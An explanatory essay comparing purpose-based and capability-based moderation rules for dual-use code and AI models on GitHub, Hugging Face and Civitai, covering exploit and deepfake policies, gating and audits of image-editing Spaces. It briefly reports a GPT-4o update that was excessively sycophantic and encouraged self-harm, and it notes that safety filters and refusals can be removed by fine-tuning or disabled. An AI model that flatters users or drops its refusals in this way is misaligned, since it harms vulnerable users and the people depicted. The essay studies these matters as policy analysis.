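# Purpose-based and capability-based rules for hosting dual-use AI code

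## What a hosting platform has to decide

GitHub and Hugging Face are websites where people publish software and AI models for others to copy and build on. GitHub opened in 2008, has belonged to Microsoft since 2018, and holds mostly ordinary program code. Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot company and later became the most widely used platform for sharing AI models. As hosts, both store and distribute what other people upload, and their staff decide what may stay. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes them as examples of a new kind of platform, where almost anyone can upload a working AI model and almost anyone else can download it.

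Most uploads require no decision from the staff, but some are as useful to a criminal as to an honest user. There are two main kinds of rule for deciding whether to host these, and they can give different results for the same file. A purpose-based rule permits or bans a project based on what it is for, judged from the maker's own account or the context. A capability-based rule considers what the project can do, whatever the maker intends.

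### Repositories, weights and downloads

Hosts store everything in repositories, which are folders that each hold one project's files, a record of past changes, and a description that the uploader writes. On GitHub the description is usually a text file named README. On Hugging Face it is the model card, where the uploader should explain what the model does, its intended uses and its limitations.

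The most important files for an AI model are its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts to produce the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as further training on additional data. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights.

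Hugging Face also lets people use a model without downloading its weights. A Space is a page on the site where a visitor can type a request or upload a picture, and a remote machine runs the model.

Whoever operates a running model can change it overnight, log what people do with it, put filters in front of it or switch it off. None of this is possible with a copy that someone has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, whose weights it has not released. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released and which people were downloading from Hugging Face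 more than three million times a month. Even if OpenAI withdrew that model everywhere, the existing copies would go on working.

Once a model has been downloaded, its developer also can no longer monitor deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. Companies that serve a model often use separate programs to screen requests and answers, but Casper and colleagues call these trivial to disable for anyone who has the model itself. Even a model released only to selected users can leak. Meta at first gave its LLaMA language model only to researchers, and somebody quickly put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator who could take it down.

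When a host removes weights, it stops future downloads from that host but does nothing about earlier ones. Removal is still useful. Casper and colleagues grant that a model can become much less accessible once its distributors stop offering it, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) treats distribution platforms as key to how easily people get hold of harmful capabilities. But removing weights in the first hour after an upload can prevent many more downloads than removing them three months later, even if the host records both removals in the same way.

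### Code that serves both ends

Dual-use code can serve legitimate or harmful ends without being changed. The problem is oldest in computer security. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, typically to break into the computer running it. GitHub hosts the Metasploit Framework, a toolkit that makes exploits easy to configure and launch. It includes EternalBlue, a set of exploits for Windows that reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency and was later used in WannaCry, a costly worldwide ransomware attack. Metasploit is also a common tool of penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report the flaws. A tester and a criminal can run the same code against the same flaw. The difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, which nobody can determine by reading the code.

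Face-swap software raises the same difficulty with images. A project called deepfakes_faceswap, on GitHub for years, takes a face from one video and lays it over a face in another. People use it for jokes and political satire, but it can also put a real woman's face into pornography without her consent, producing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The creators wrote in the README that the tool "is not for creating inappropriate content". Gorwa and Veale think the contributors knew people would use it that way, because some of them opened anonymous second accounts to work on it. That is odd on GitHub, where programmers build reputations on public contributions, and odder still for a project that more than 45,000 users had marked as a favourite by late 2023. The anonymous accounts are fair evidence that the contributors expected this misuse, but weaker evidence that they wanted it, since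 a person can be embarrassed by a tool's users and still care mainly about the engineering.

### Content and tool at once

Hosts can draw on the rules for posts that social networks have spent two decades writing, and on GitHub's experience with disputed software. Gorwa and Veale's central argument is that neither precedent fits an AI model, because a model can contain content and be an open-ended tool at the same time.

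Generative models memorise some of their training data. GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1% of its own, in a test where researchers gave it the opening of a passage and checked whether it continued word for word. Models also produce things that no single document contained, such as a biography of a private person pieced together from scattered pages, or a real person's voice speaking words that person never spoke. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt retrieves a private record or an illegal picture, the model works as a compressed file, and a host that stores the model is in effect storing the record or the picture.

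A model is harder to moderate than a post because the moderator can't see the content it will produce. They have a very large file of numbers, usually no view of the training data, and no way of knowing what will come out until people start prompting. Gorwa and Veale ask when a model becomes legally equivalent to a picture it could produce. It might be when the uploader bundles the model with a prompt that yields the picture, when such prompts become public, or from the start, because the model already has the ability. Rules written for posts don't address this, because a post already contains the content being judged. GitHub faced a similar problem in 2019, when copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, appeared on the site. Staff removed them and cited a ban on "posting sexually obscene content", although the dispute was over a program that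 makes such pictures.

Rules for conventional software don't fit general-purpose models well, because a skilled reviewer can read the functions somebody wrote into a program, but a model has no such list. People use models for tasks their makers never thought of, which makes misuse hard to foresee. Models can also multiply harm. One image may distress the people who see it, but a model connected to an automated account can keep producing and posting new ones.

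The misfit is worse for some models than for others. If somebody fine-tunes an image model on photographs of one actress and names the result after her, a moderator can classify it almost as easily as a picture. The general model it was built from is harder to classify, because it made the actress's model possible even though its description and its maker may both be entirely innocent.

### What a host can do

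Removal is only one of the available steps, and by Gorwa and Veale's account hosts tend to avoid it whenever a model has some plausible good use. The measures run from soft to hard:

- Staff can leave the repository up and make it harder to find, by dropping it from search results, feeds or the trending page.
- They can put a warning in front of it. On Hugging Face a repository with the tag "Not For All Audiences" opens with a pop-up, which the visitor clicks away.
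- They can switch off conveniences such as the built-in demo or one-click deployment, so that only people with some technical skill can use the model.
- They can require a log-in. GitHub apparently did this to deepfakes_faceswap in 2018 and dropped it at some point in 2019.
- They can have the repository gated, which means that the files open only after the visitor logs in and accepts terms, or after the uploader approves the request. When Meta released Llama 2, Hugging Face opened it only to email addresses on a list that came from outside the platform.
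- They can disable or delete the repository.
- They can ban the account behind it, or report its owner to the authorities.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) gives a shorter series of escalating steps for models that users flag as high risk: reduce the model's visibility, ask the owner to turn on gating, ask the owner to make the model private, and disable access. The second and third steps are requests, which suit a careless uploader but do little about a malicious one.

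The middle steps are weaker than they look. When Gorwa and Veale wrote, Hugging Face did not check the contact details people gave at a gate, so the two suggest that such gates could be called "friction theatre". Once one person has passed the gate, the points about downloads apply again.

In an early case, Hugging Face's staff considered several of these options within days. In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, used the model to post there about 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. The company had no content policy that covered it. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, disliked the experiment but at first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled the demo and one-click deployment. Staff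 then looked for a licence or gate that would reliably restrict the model to research, found none, and blocked access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool". The objection has some force, because researchers who build detectors for toxic speech could have used GPT-4chan. Hugging Face never showed otherwise, but it had found no reliable way to separate those researchers from other users.

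### Three million models

In August 2023 Hugging Face hosted a little over 300,000 model repositories, few enough that senior staff could argue about a single one in public. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported more than 3 million models in September 2026, roughly ten times as many, along with 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and more than 18 million users.

The same announcement disclosed that Nvidia, the chipmaker that Jensen Huang runs, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang promised that the site would stay open and would carry open-weight models "from every model builder", but the promise does not cover which uploads may stay up. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will be writing rules that bind its own releases. The US Justice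 Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters story that Stan (2026) relayed in October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Regulators had not yet cleared the purchase on December 4, and the companies still aimed to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

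### Four things a rule can look at

Staff need grounds for whichever step they take, and they can look for them in four places. The face-swap project shows that these sources can lead to very different decisions.

A host can judge a project by its purpose, capability, actual use or safeguards. A purpose-based rule relies on the README, the title and surrounding material, and would allow deepfakes_faceswap on its stated purpose. A strict capability-based rule would remove it, even though people also use it for satire, because software that can put any face into any video can put one into a pornographic video. A rule based on actual use requires the host to find out what people have done with the tool, which in practice means acting after somebody has been harmed. A safeguard-based rule permits a project only if it has reasonable protections against a named misuse, such as a filter that refuses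 nude footage. A sentence in a README wouldn't count, because it doesn't prevent misuse. A filter might prevent some, though anyone who has the code can try to remove it.

Gorwa and Veale use the first three, which they call intended, potential and realised uses, and compare them to legal standards. Intended use resembles a test of intent. Realised use resembles a test of knowledge, under which the host becomes responsible once it learns of the misuse. Potential use resembles strict liability, under which neither intent nor knowledge matters. Hosts' written policies seldom separate the three. Hugging Face's 2023 content policy, for example, banned some material for what its makers "designed" it to do and other material for how people "used" it.

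Of the three, Gorwa and Veale consider intended use the easiest for a host to apply, since the uploader states it on the model card or the moderator can infer it from the title. The others require real-world monitoring, foresight, and staff who can weigh technical evidence. A site with three million models that relies heavily on user reports for moderation has a strong incentive to choose the easiest test. But that test depends on the uploader providing some description of the model. *Monet* (2026), a survey of image models that people have tailored for harmful services, traced an archive of such models to a small number of Hugging Face repositories, most of which had no meaningful model card.

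## Rules that ask what a project is for

A project can have a purpose in four senses, and the hosts' rules mix them. The uploader may state a purpose in the README or on the model card. The programmer may build one into the code, as with a program that can only turn photographs of people into fake nudes, even if the README states a different purpose. A moderator may infer one from context, such as the project's name, the sites it links to or the files stored beside it. Or a purpose may emerge from use, once enough people have downloaded the project and most have used it for the same thing.

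These often conflict, and GitHub has publicly debated which should count, in 2021 over exploits and in 2024 over deepfakes. The two resulting rules treat doubtful projects quite differently.

### The exploit that started the argument

In March 2021 attackers were breaking into Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, through four flaws that Microsoft had announced on March 2. By press estimates they had already got into at least 30,000 servers in the United States. About a week after the announcement, Nguyen Jang, an independent security researcher, posted a proof of concept on GitHub, code demonstrating an attack that combined two of the flaws. GitHub took it down within hours. Jang told Vice (*Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*) that the code needed adjusting before it would run and would help people studying the bug. Jang had also written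 a blog post to get administrators to patch their servers before it was too late.

Jang's stated purpose was defensive. GitHub did not dispute this, and a spokesperson agreed that such code has educational and research value. GitHub removed the code anyway because its policy then banned "active" exploits, as CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* reported, and attackers were using this flaw at the time. The decision looked worse because Microsoft owns GitHub and makes Exchange Server. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub's Proposed Policy Updates* reported some experts' reply that GitHub had removed exploits for other companies' products too. The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021) reported that GitHub also let Jang and others post the code again, so it is hard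 to say what the removal achieved.

The bigger problem was that the policy itself banned far more than GitHub wanted. Read literally, its prohibition on content that "contains or installs any active malware or exploits" covered Metasploit. A commenter pointed this out in the public discussion that vollmera (2021) opened for GitHub that April, adding that GitHub clearly hadn't been enforcing the policy as written.

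Mike Hanley, then GitHub's chief security officer, announced the discussion in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021), which contrasted "actively harmful content" with "at-rest code" that supports security research. But the first draft of the policy would have banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm", so whether a project was allowed would have depended on how strangers used it. Robert Graham of Errata Security objected that hackers had already automated the download of his code in their attacks, which technically put him in breach. Another commenter cited mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from Windows, which had helped to get flaws in Windows fixed but was also used by nearly every attacker. A third expected attackers to start using defenders' tools on purpose so that GitHub would delete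 them, while the attackers kept using their own private versions.

Hanley conceded in the thread that the draft had failed to convey what GitHub meant. Hanley said that dual-use software was welcome, naming mimikatz and Metasploit, and rejected sorting such projects by motive, writing "we do not intend or want to adjudicate intent". GitHub revised the text twice in May and adopted it when the comment period closed. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, GitHub's announcement, listed explicit permission for dual-use security work as the first change.

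### What the exploit rule bans now

GitHub now forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", meaning attacks that destroy data, damage equipment, use up a system's resources or knock a service offline. People may not, for example, use GitHub to deliver malicious programs or to run command-and-control servers, which attackers use to send orders to infected computers.

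GitHub's ban applies only where there is "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring". On the malware page, this phrase is rather oddly attached to the definition of technical harms. GitHub repeats it in its general Acceptable Use Policies, where it clearly qualifies the forbidden content or activity.

A purpose is "explicit" if the project's README states a research use. It is "implicit" if the README is missing or poor but the legitimate use is obvious to anyone in the field. "Prior to the abuse occurring" means that the purpose must exist before the abuse does. A tool that a penetration tester uploads in January still meets this condition if a criminal gang starts using it in March. If the gang uploads a file for infected machines to fetch, adding a research disclaimer after the first complaint is too late.

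How much this rule bans depends on how little it takes to count as a dual-use purpose. One commenter in the 2021 thread, who made clear they were not speaking for GitHub, argued that notifying the world of a flaw is a dual-use purpose in itself. On that reading, the rule would allow a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw unless its owner had posted it to support an attack, and it would affect hardly anyone except attackers who use GitHub to carry out their attacks.

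GitHub also writes that it assumes "positive intention" behind such projects. Because of this assumption and the word "implicit", moderators seldom have to investigate a project's purpose, even though the rule is based on purpose. This is consistent with Hanley's remark about not judging intent.

GitHub makes an exception based on how a project is used. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict a dual-use project to interrupt an attack that relies on the site to distribute its code. In most such cases it puts the project behind a log-in. This works well because malware that automatically fetches a file from a public address fails when the address requires an account, while a researcher with an account can still read the file. GitHub disables or deletes the project only as a last resort, where a log-in isn't possible. It commits to contacting the owner where it can, making the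 restriction temporary where feasible, and leaving other copies alone.

GitHub probably could not justify removing Jang's exploit under this text. Attackers were exploiting the flaw, but nobody reported that they were downloading Jang's copy from GitHub on any scale. If they had been, GitHub might have deleted the code rather than put it behind a log-in, because Jang had posted it as a gist, a lightweight page for sharing snippets, and GitHub gives gists as an example of a place where it can't require a log-in.

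GitHub recommends that owners of risky projects include a disclaimer in the README and a contact address for complaints, but requires neither. In its 2021 draft, GitHub had asked for both, and researchers protested that a named contact would expose people who publish anonymously to legal pressure.

GitHub does not extend this leniency to npm, the registry it also runs, from which JavaScript programmers install ready-made packages. It regards npm as a platform "primarily for installation and run-time use of code, and not for research". Somebody in the thread asked whether that ruled out experiments with dependency confusion, which means publishing a package under the name of a company's internal one so that the company's machines install the wrong package. The answer was that GitHub actively removes such packages to protect users, and that researchers should not expect theirs to stay up for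 long. GitHub may therefore accept a file in a repository but remove the same file from npm, because the two serve different purposes. A visitor to a repository can read an exploit without running it, whereas somebody who installs a package generally means to run it and may never read the code.

### From the deepfake proposal to the present rule

In April 2024 GitHub tried to apply the same approach to synthetic media. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* cited that year's elections, several prominent cases of fake sexual images, and the many bills that followed those cases. The proposed clause banned any project "designed for" using synthetic or manipulated media to make non-consensual intimate imagery, misinformation or disinformation, and any that would "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" doing so. GitHub limited the ban to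 these projects because it sees some educational value in any public code. It gave the example of security researchers, who read the source code of exploits to build detectors.

In the comments on GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, one person asked whether the ban covered Stable Diffusion, the open image generator, and the many programs built around it. A GitHub employee replied that it did not affect general-purpose tools, only those that people create specifically for making non-consensual intimate images or disinformation, or that encourage it. The commenter had expected that answer and had asked whether it would make the policy largely ineffective, given how many deepfakes are made with Stable Diffusion. The employee argued that removing tools "configured for harm" would significantly limit what a mass audience can access.

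Another commenter asked about "uncensored" models, meaning language models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. GitHub replied that the policy would generally not prohibit such models, or code for making them, when people share them for research. A third commenter had reported game-cheating software several years earlier and been told that nothing would happen. They asked why AI tools deserved special treatment, and GitHub acknowledged the question but gave no explanation.

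None of this changed the wording, according to *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024), an account of GitHub's moderation by members of its own staff. The company answered questions and put the text into force on May 21.

In September 2025 GitHub proposed splitting its policies into separate pages, including one on synthetic media and AI tools that would be extended to cover child sexual abuse material and violent extremism. jessephus (2025) opened the change for GitHub on September 16 and merged it on October 23, moving the section on synthetic media from the misinformation policy to its own page.

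GitHub seems to have dropped disinformation in the move, as its current page on AI tools does not mention it. GitHub still forbids users to post manipulated media that is likely to deceive the public harmfully, but its misinformation policy no longer contains a clause about tools. A program written to fabricate videos of a candidate therefore breaks neither policy, although posting such a video still breaks GitHub's rules. GitHub's announcement described the additions but gave no reason for the deletion, even though election disinformation had been half of the original case for the rule.

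### The synthetic media rule, clause by clause

GitHub's remaining ban is limited to three outputs: sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, and sexually explicit media of people without their consent. It does not cover software for cloning a voice to defraud someone, though GitHub's other policies may.

Each kind of output has its own policy. GitHub defines extremist content broadly enough to include manifestos, the glorification of attacks, and code or guides that "facilitate" extremist activity. To detect child abuse material, GitHub uses human review and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Hash matching can't recognise a program that would make new pictures, so GitHub needs the rule on tools as well as the rule on images.

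The rule's verbs correspond fairly well to the different senses of purpose. "Designed for" refers to what the programmer built in. "Encourage" and "promote" refer mostly to what the maintainers write. "Suggest in any way" allows inference from context. "Support" is harder to place, because a face-swap program supports making NCII in the ordinary technical sense that it can be used to make it. On that reading, the rule would become capability-based and would also exclude Stable Diffusion. GitHub's promise to spare general-purpose tools rules out this reading, but GitHub made that promise in a comment thread, not in the rule itself.

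The verbs also cover the *use* of language models and media tools, so a collection of prompts or a tutorial could break the rule without containing a model.

Moderators examine the project "in context". The evidence GitHub lists includes how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which external sites it links to, and what kind of support its maintainers give. Support may be the most revealing, because a maintainer can write an unobjectionable README and then help someone on the project's discussion page get better results with pornographic footage. Moderators can also consider any other relevant facts that indicate "a likelihood of furthering" a prohibited use. Under that wording, a moderator has to assess the project's probable consequences and need not establish what the maintainer privately wanted.

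GitHub modelled its media rule on its exploit rule, but the two differ in how they treat a project that doesn't state its purpose. GitHub presumes good intentions behind exploit code, so an unstated purpose can count in the project's favour. The media rule has no such presumption, and an unstated purpose can only count against the project. This difference is probably right, because penetration testing is a profession with millions of ordinary clients, and nobody has an equivalent legitimate need for pictures in the three banned categories.

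### "Designed to" on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's content policy has a counterpart to the exploit rule. It restricts "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content here includes models. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces the rule. The policy is dated April 10, 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* had recorded no change to it by late October 2026.

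The clause has no exemption for dual-use work and no presumption in the uploader's favour, so a decision depends entirely on how a moderator reads the word "designed". The word clearly covers a model trained to write ransomware. A moderator could decide either way, without misreading the clause, on a model trained to find and exploit flaws for penetration testers, because the testers' access is authorised but the exploits the model writes work just as well for anyone else.

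The next item in the list covers content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Files don't attempt anything, so the wording is ambiguous. It could cover any model that will write malware on request, but that would include a great many capable coding models, and Hugging Face plainly doesn't apply it that way. It could instead cover only models made to write malware, but then it adds little to the previous item.

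Elsewhere Hugging Face relies less on purpose. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent the company's core value, both for what visitors see and for how people's identities are represented. Under that standard, an uploader who makes sexual images of an actress needs her consent, whether the motive is malice, admiration or humour. The policy also has a safeguard-based rule, which requires uploaders to take appropriate steps beforehand to minimise the risk that anyone could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face staff also wrote in 2023 that the company would consider a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it, but they did not list the uploader's stated purpose.

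### One program, three repositories

Suppose three GitHub repositories contain identical code for a face-swap program. The README in the first says the program is for dubbing films, by fitting a translator's mouth movements to an actor's face. The README in the second links to a forum where people trade fake nudes. The third has no README.

The film-dubbing repository can make NCII as well as the other two, but it stays up because its stated purpose is legitimate, the program is general, and nothing surrounding it contradicts the description.

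The repository with the links is close to a real case, that of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping project released in 2018. *DeepFaceLab* (2020) describes it as a tool for entertainment and as a source of high-quality forgeries for people who build detectors. In the spring of 2024 its maintainer, who uses the name iperov, reported in the comment thread that GitHub was going to remove the project in three days. GitHub's staff replied that they did not want to drive this research out of public view, offered more time, and explained that from then on they expected projects not to link to sites that promote and distribute NCII. The linked site was for deepfake pornography. iperov protested that the links led only to its forum, and that wording like GitHub's would cover even Photoshop.

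GitHub wanted a few links removed, which would leave the program working as before. The request makes sense as an attempt to separate the tool from a community that could teach newcomers to abuse it, but it does nothing about people who had already found the forum. GitHub also had little choice about the form of the request. Tucker and colleagues explain that its moderators cannot edit or hide a single file in someone's repository, so they can only restrict the whole repository or ask its owner to change it.

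GitHub had faced a similar dispute in 2020, when it took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after the American record industry complained. It reinstated the program after lawyers explained how it worked and the maintainer dealt with some test examples that referred to copyrighted works. There too, a small change to the context settled part of the dispute over what the software was for.

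That leaves the repository with no README, which is common. Tucker and colleagues estimate that about 56% of public repositories have one, not counting copies of other projects. Without a README, a moderator has to rely on other evidence, which is sometimes enough. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model of a young actress. Its file name was unrevealing and its description referred only to liking her pink dress, but it sat in a directory full of models that were clearly for pornography. If the face-swap program sits alone in a new account, however, no facts "indicate a likelihood" of anything, and it stays up.

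This gives uploaders an incentive to be less open. The owner of the second repository gets a warning for disclosing the project's associations, while the owner of the third, who may have the same users in mind, gets none.

### The argument for judging by purpose

The reasoning behind these rules has three premises:

1. The same code serves good and bad ends, so a host can't tell from what the code does whether to keep it.
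2. The purpose of a project does separate the good ends from the bad.
3. Context reveals the purpose well enough for a moderator to act on it.

If all three hold, a host should keep or remove dual-use projects according to the purpose that their context reveals.

Metasploit, Stable Diffusion and face-swapping code in general plainly have both legitimate and harmful uses. This is much less true of narrow tools. DeepNude's purpose, for example, was clear from its function, without a README. The words "designed for" in purpose-based rules already cover such programs, but a moderator who applies those words is reading the code to see what it does. For narrow tools, purpose-based and capability-based rules therefore lead to the same decision.

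Even if code serves both good and bad ends, it may serve the bad one far more, and a host might then reasonably refuse it. GitHub's exploit policy rests on the judgement that publishing such code is a "net benefit" to security, which people disputed after the Exchange removal. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued that a public exploit can push organisations to patch. Other analysts countered that some small organisations can't patch quickly, and Matt Graeber of Red Canary wanted researchers to keep exploits to themselves and publish defensive advice instead. The security company Tenable wrote in the 2021 thread that the removal had deprived defenders of the code while attackers moved to underground forums to share it.

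GitHub's judgement about exploits seems sound to the extent that defenders can act on what they learn. It applies less well to deepfakes. A developer of face-swapping software argued in 2024, with some merit, that removals would leave nothing to train detectors on. But a woman whose face is in a pornographic video gains very little when a detector confirms that the video is fake, whereas a patch protects a server from the exploit.

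The premise that purpose separates good ends from bad is the weakest of the three, because a project shows its maker's purpose when what matters is the user's. Jang meant to warn administrators, but the code would have worked equally well for an attacker. GitHub made a similar point in its *NTIA Submission 2024* (2024), comments to the US government on open-weight models, where it urged regulators to evaluate whole AI systems and to consider the context of deployment and "user intent" along with the model. A host can see neither the context nor the intent once somebody has downloaded the files.

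The best reply is the one GitHub's employee gave about mass audiences, that the maker's purpose matters because it affects who uses the project. A project that advertises fake nudes, links to the right forum and helps beginners will attract people who want fake nudes and could not have made them with general software. Removing it stops some of these unskilled abusers, though not the skilled ones. This seems plausible, although GitHub published no figures to support it, and it is a more modest claim than the original premise. The argument is also stronger for image tools than for exploits, because most people who would put a classmate's face into pornography are amateurs, while the groups that broke into Exchange could write their own code.

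Judging a project by its context is difficult because the uploader writes most of that context. The Record wrote that anyone could once upload malware to GitHub, call it "security research" and expect the staff to leave it alone. A commenter in 2024 asked what would happen if a deepfake tool were marketed as something else, in the way that shops sell sex toys as massage wands. Outsiders who search for models by name have the same difficulty. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports finding more than 29,000 models by searching Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for words such as "undress", "petite" and "teen", but cautions that no single term confirms what a model is for.

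However, an uploader who hides a tool's purpose from moderators also hides it from the intended users, unless they get the address somewhere else. The uploader also can't control all the evidence of that purpose, such as other users' questions, old links and neighbouring files. Some of the best evidence is outside the host's site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* covered models once hosted on Civitai that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. The reporter could trace them because two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had a spreadsheet of what Civitai had deleted.

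A project's context reveals its purpose fairly well, but a person has to examine it. GitHub, which hosted 518 million projects in September 2025, has some automatic flagging for spam but relies on human reviewers for other violations, because a person needs to read the code.

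## Rules that ask what a project can do

Under a capability-based rule, a host would treat the three face-swap repositories alike because their code is identical, regardless of the forum links, the film-dubbing description or the missing README. Uploaders would gain nothing by hiding what a project is for. But the host would have to establish what the program does, then decide whether to refuse that function to everyone, including people dubbing films.

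### Functions, thresholds and proxies

The simplest capability-based rule bans a specific function, and a moderator decides whether a project has it. Hugging Face already checks for one banned function, malware hidden in a model's files. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the security company Protect AI scans models there for malicious code, and visitors can see the results before they download. A virus damages the downloader's computer whatever the uploader intended, so the scan needs no information about intent. Looking for a virus in a file is also much easier than working out what a language model might write on request.

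Many capabilities come in degrees, and for these a host needs a measured threshold, meaning a test and a score above which it refuses the project. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) built such a test of image-editing Spaces for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, and describe it in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*. Detecting nudity is not enough, because people also make sexual pictures of consenting or imaginary subjects. A Space therefore fails only if the edited picture is sexual and the face in it still matches the face in the original photograph. Open-source software can score how closely the faces match.

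The result depends on how alike two faces must be to count as the same person. If the testers set the threshold low, they will flag an editor that replaces the woman in the photograph with a stranger who looks like her. If they set it high, an editor that slightly distorts her face will pass, even though her classmates would still recognize her. Bouchaud and Faddoul admit that the threshold is arbitrary.

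A score also depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that refuses a plain request may comply after a little fine-tuning, which anyone who downloads the weights can do. *Video Deepfake Abuse* checked what the developers of ten popular open video models had published about testing, and none mentioned testing a model after harmful fine-tuning. A low score on the original model is therefore weak evidence of what its derivatives can do.

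A host that can't test a capability directly can use a proxy, an easily measured trait that tends to go with it. The best-known proxy is training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which some laws use to identify the most capable models. Narrower abilities have proxies too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 80% of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, the image-model site, were tagged as LoRA adapters, small add-on files that adapt a large image model to one subject or style. A ban on LoRA adapters would have removed most of Civitai's celebrity models, but it would have missed a fifth of them and deleted many harmless adapters, such as those that imitate watercolour.

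### Civitai bans real people

Civitai instead banned models for a specific function, reproducing the likeness of real people. The site had hosted many such models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 of its files and found that 33,804, about 15%, were adapters made to reproduce somebody's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* criticized the site's terms for leaving it unclear whether users needed the person's consent.

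Payment companies forced the change. Civitai first stopped users from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. This did not satisfy its card payment processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that credit card purchases of Buzz, the currency users spend on generating images, would stop on May 23, 2025.

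Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), published the day before the cut-off, announced that the site was removing every model and image based on a real person. Civitai said it had to make the change to continue talks with specialist payment partners, and also cited new laws. The ban applies "regardless of context or rating" and covers private individuals as well as celebrities, including in pictures suitable for children. Civitai said it would remove fan art of Indiana Jones, for example, because the character has Harrison Ford's face.

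Civitai's ban on likeness models applies whatever the uploader's intention. It covers fan tributes and even models that people trained on their own faces, where consent is not in doubt. Civitai acknowledged that many users valued this material and said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might let some likeness models return. The site therefore seems to have banned models for what they can do because it could not check whether the person depicted had agreed.

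Civitai could use such a blunt rule because the function it bans is narrow. Hardly anyone needs an adapter for one actress's face except to make her likeness, so the ban has few side effects outside that hobby. The narrowness also limits what the ban can achieve. Early versions of Stable Diffusion could already draw celebrities without an add-on, and the ban doesn't cover a general model like that because it is not "based on" any one person.

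Rules on models of real people are also easier to enforce for celebrities than for private individuals. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai's own account of its moderation that year, lists software that detects celebrities and other "persons of interest". Such software compares faces with those of known people, so it may have no reference image for a model of somebody's former girlfriend.

The ban worked commercially. In November 2025, Civitai reported that it had launched a version of its site with Stripe, a mainstream payment company, a month earlier. It credited its moderation system, which let compliance partners see how much control it had. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a similar site, also "temporarily" restricted models of real celebrities under the same pressure. It is less clear how much the ban reduced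 abuse, because users had copied the models before Civitai deleted them and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

### The audit of Hugging Face's Spaces

Hugging Face has no ban like Civitai's. In July 2026, AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit of what Hugging Face's Spaces can do and what visitors ask of them. On June 25, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task. They used a language model, GLM-5.2, to check the source code of those that produce images or video for filters on what users submit or what the Space returns. Only 3% of the Spaces had a filter on output, and none had one on input. The filter was typically a ready-made checker from Stable Diffusion that withholds pictures it classifies as explicit.

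This count covers only filters that a Space's author wrote into the code. A model may also refuse because of how its developer trained it, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested that separately. They took the nine models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant for image editing, gave each an AI-generated picture of a person, and asked in one plain sentence for an undressed version. Seven of the nine complied. Nine is a small sample, but these were the models a visitor looking for an image editor was most likely to find. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

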